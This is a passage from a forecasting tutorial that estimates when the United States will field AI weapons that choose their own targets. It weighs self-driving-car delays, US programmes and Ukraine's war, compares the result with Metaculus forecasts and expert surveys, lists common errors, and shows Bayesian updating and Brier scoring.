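The forecast moves six months later because weapons testers have to stage every scenario, which limits the number of trials. The delay is short because small drones make thousands of trials practical and the Pentagon can approve a weapon on less evidence. Cutting tests may not save much time. Steckler warns that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage adoption, because trust will determine how widely troops use AI.

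Enemy countermeasures add another 12 months to the forecast. Developers might need 18 months to prepare the weapon for jamming and deception, but jamming also makes armies want autonomy sooner, which shortens the delay by about six months.

Tolerance for error brings the date only six months earlier. An army can accept misses and lost drones that would ruin a taxi company, but the question requires places where the weapon could attack the wrong target, and armies tolerate those mistakes much less. A legal ban, however, could prevent fielding. Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021), a question on a public forecasting site, has stood at 5 per cent for a signature before 2031. A statute could have the same effect as a treaty, and a signed treaty might have no effect, so 5 per cent is a reasonable allowance for a legal ban, which means multiplying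 every chance of fielding by 0.95.

To move the forecast six months later, the forecaster replaces each probability with the original probability for the date six months earlier. The chance by October 2028 becomes the old chance by April 2028, which is 20 per cent, halfway between 10 and 30 per cent.

| Chance by October of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 | 2035 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
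| Cars, unadjusted | 10% | 30% | 45% | 55% | 70% | 20% |
| After scarce trials (6 months later) | 4% | 20% | 38% | 53% | 68% | 20% |
| After enemies (12 months later) | 0% | 4% | 20% | 48% | 64% | 20% |
| After tolerance and law (6 months earlier, × 0.95) | 0% | 10% | 29% | 48% | 63% | 24% |

The forecast raises the chance for 2027 from zero to 1 per cent because the Pentagon could rush a weapon out under a waiver. The adjustment for enemies changes the forecast most. Without it, the chance of readiness by October 2029 would be 43 per cent instead of 29.

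### Weighting cars, military programmes and Ukraine

American military programmes and the war in Ukraine give two more estimates, which need fewer corrections than the one from self-driving cars because they already include military buyers or a real enemy. The figures for both are illustrative. The American programmes suggest a late date, because the median delay ratio for their four goals was at least 2.1, one goal will never be met, and none required a machine to choose targets. Ukraine suggests an earlier date, because terminal guidance reached combat within about two years of the invasion. The date isn't earlier still because people select most targets even after almost five years of war.

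| Weights (cars / US programmes / Ukraine) | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2031 | 2035 | Never | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars only | 1% | 10% | 29% | 48% | 63% | 24% | 2032 |
| US programmes only | 1% | 5% | 15% | 35% | 55% | 30% | 2034 |
| Ukraine only | 10% | 30% | 45% | 65% | 80% | 10% | 2030 |
| 40 / 40 / 20 | 3% | 12% | 27% | 46% | 63% | 24% | 2032 |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 6% | 21% | 36% | 56% | 72% | 17% | 2031 |

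Each mixed figure is a weighted average. For October 2029, the main forecast is 0.4 × 29% + 0.4 × 15% + 0.2 × 45% ≈ 27%.

The weight on Ukraine should depend mainly on the chance of a major war. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who interviewed members of the Ukrainian armed forces, concludes that barriers to military AI, such as cultural norms, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base, are large in peacetime and even in a limited war. A total war with a country such as China would lower most of them, but Chinese drone parts would still be hard to replace quickly. The 40/40/20 weights suit a country that is worried about such a war but not fighting one. The last row is for a forecaster who thinks such a war is more likely than not.

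The choice of weights affects the estimated chance of readiness by October 2029 much more than the chance by 2035. The 2029 estimate is 29 per cent using only cars, 15 per cent using only US programmes and 45 per cent using only Ukraine. The highest of these is three times the lowest, compared with about one and a half times for 2035. A forecaster who has to give a near date should therefore spend more time on the weights than on the exact delay ratio.

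### Common mistakes

It is easy to change the milestone midway because people use the same words for different machines. When Agrawal and colleagues reviewed predictions about self-driving cars, they had to infer the level of automation from context for the many sources that did not state it. The same thing happens with weapons. In a hearing transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator describes America's first use of one-way attack drones in combat, in Iran. Anyone who counts those drones as autonomous weapons will conclude that such weapons have already arrived, although the senator doesn't say that the drones chose their own targets.

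Navigation causes the same confusion. In Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026), the Army's technology chief, Alex Miller, argues that if a Coco delivery robot can find its way, "surely your Army can figure this out". His argument applies to supply robots, not to choosing targets. A forecaster is making this mistake if their probability jumps when nobody has learned anything new about target selection.

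Counting a correction twice usually produces a date later than any of the separate estimates. For example, the Ukraine estimate already includes jamming and decoys, so adding the 12 months for enemies would wrongly move its even-chance date from 2030 to 2031. The error is larger with a published forecast that already allows for delay. If independent forecasters expect an event in May 2031, 4.4 years after 5 December 2026, multiplying that wait by the cars' 1.8 moves the date to November 2034.

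Another mistake is to treat one company's record as the whole reference class. A forecaster can check for this by leaving that company out and seeing how far the answer moves. Using only Elon Musk's predictions, with ratios above 3.6, would forecast the weapon for after the end of 2032, while using only those that came true through Waymo's service, with ratios of 1.0 to 1.8, would forecast it for between October 2027 and May 2029. The leading company can also change. Brooks points out that Cruise was the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city, a few years before General Motors closed it.

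People who count an announcement as a deployment can usually cite a speech, memo or contract, but not a unit that has received the weapon. In *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks* (2026), the director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group told the Senate that autonomous capabilities were already a reality on the battlefield. He gave no fielding date, and his main example, Russia's Rubicon unit, was about how Russia organises its drone forces. *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars*, a forum post, quotes Ukraine's then deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, stating an aim, "We strive for full autonomy".

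Brooks explains why such statements mislead. New research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, but people often assume they move together. Three years ago, *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) raised the possibility of faster decisions, but the Pentagon has still not publicly confirmed approving a weapon that would meet the criteria of the target-selection question.

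### Published forecasts and surveys

The closest published forecast is a Metaculus (2025) question on when any G-20 country will have lethal AI weapons in service that need no human in the loop. One Metaculus page gives a median of May 2031, with a 25 per cent chance by late April 2029, a 75 per cent chance by July 2037 and a 7.4 per cent chance of a date after January 2050. Another page gives a median of April 2031. Only 17 people had contributed to either forecast.

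The United States belongs to the G-20, so an American weapon that met the target-selection question should also settle the Metaculus one. The American forecast should therefore never be higher, and it isn't:

| Date | Metaculus, any G-20 country | 40 / 40 / 20 forecast, United States |
|---|---|---|
| April 2029 | 25% | 20% |
| May 2031 | 50% | 42% |

The gap between the American and Metaculus forecasts looks too small, though. Russia is also in the G-20 and may already have such a weapon in the V2U, so the chance for any member should be well above the chance for the United States alone. Either the American forecast is too high or the Metaculus one is too low. The disputed evidence about the V2U suggests that a low Metaculus forecast explains at least part of the problem, but a forecaster could reasonably lower the American figures by a few points too.

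Expert surveys are less useful because they ask about earlier milestones. For *Negative Multiplicity* (2022), Favaro, Renic and Kühn asked 30 experts in autumn 2021 to rate the maturity of 12 military technologies, including AI for weapons, on a nine-point scale. The experts expected all 12 to be deployable by 2040 in the United States, Russia and China, but only half by 2030. On that scale, a technology counts as deployable once a prototype has been demonstrated in an operational environment, a much earlier milestone than hundreds of approved weapons. The researchers also warn that offering no date after 2040 may have influenced the answers. All the experts were based in Western Europe or North America, and they answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

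Older forecasts give some reason to trust long-range predictions about military technology, but less reason to trust those about autonomous weapons. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) checked forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. According to Favaro and colleagues, the forecasts were fairly accurate overall but less so for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects. Autonomous weapons depend heavily on the first kind because choosing targets is mostly a matter of processing information.

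### Updating and scoring the forecast

The forecast changes even when nothing happens. If October 2028 arrives without the weapon, the 12 per cent chance that it would have come by then has gone, and the remaining 88 per cent becomes the new total. The chance by October 2031 falls from 46 per cent to

(46 − 12) ÷ (100 − 12) ≈ 39%,

and the chance of "never" rises from 24 to 27 per cent.

Bayes' rule updates the forecast on new evidence by multiplying the odds of fielding by how many times more likely the evidence is if fielding will happen by October 2031 than if it won't. A chance of 46 per cent is odds of 0.46 ÷ 0.54, or 0.85. Suppose the Pentagon confirms that it has approved the development of a suitable weapon, and assume for illustration that this news is four times as likely if fielding will happen by then. The odds rise to 3.4, which is a chance of 77 per cent. The opening of a new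 headquarters should change the forecast much less, because the Pentagon would probably open it either way.

The submitted forecast should also account for secrecy. A forecaster who gives the event a 46 per cent chance, but thinks one such deployment in ten would stay hidden for more than a year after the closing date, should submit 41 per cent, because that is the chance that the question ends in "yes".

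The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* includes a question on whether AI's main professional society would take a position on "killer robots". The crowd of 15 said 17 per cent and the answer was no, so its score was

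(0.17 − 0)² ≈ 0.029.

If the society had taken a position, the score would have been 0.83², or about 0.69.

One good score doesn't show that 17 per cent was the right number, because a forecast of 1 per cent would have scored even better. Forecasters need many results to tell skill from luck, and the yearly probabilities in this forecast don't provide many, because a single event settles all of them. Smaller questions that close sooner can help, such as whether the Pentagon will publish a new Directive by June 2027, or whether the published results of its next drone trial will include how often the software picked the wrong object.
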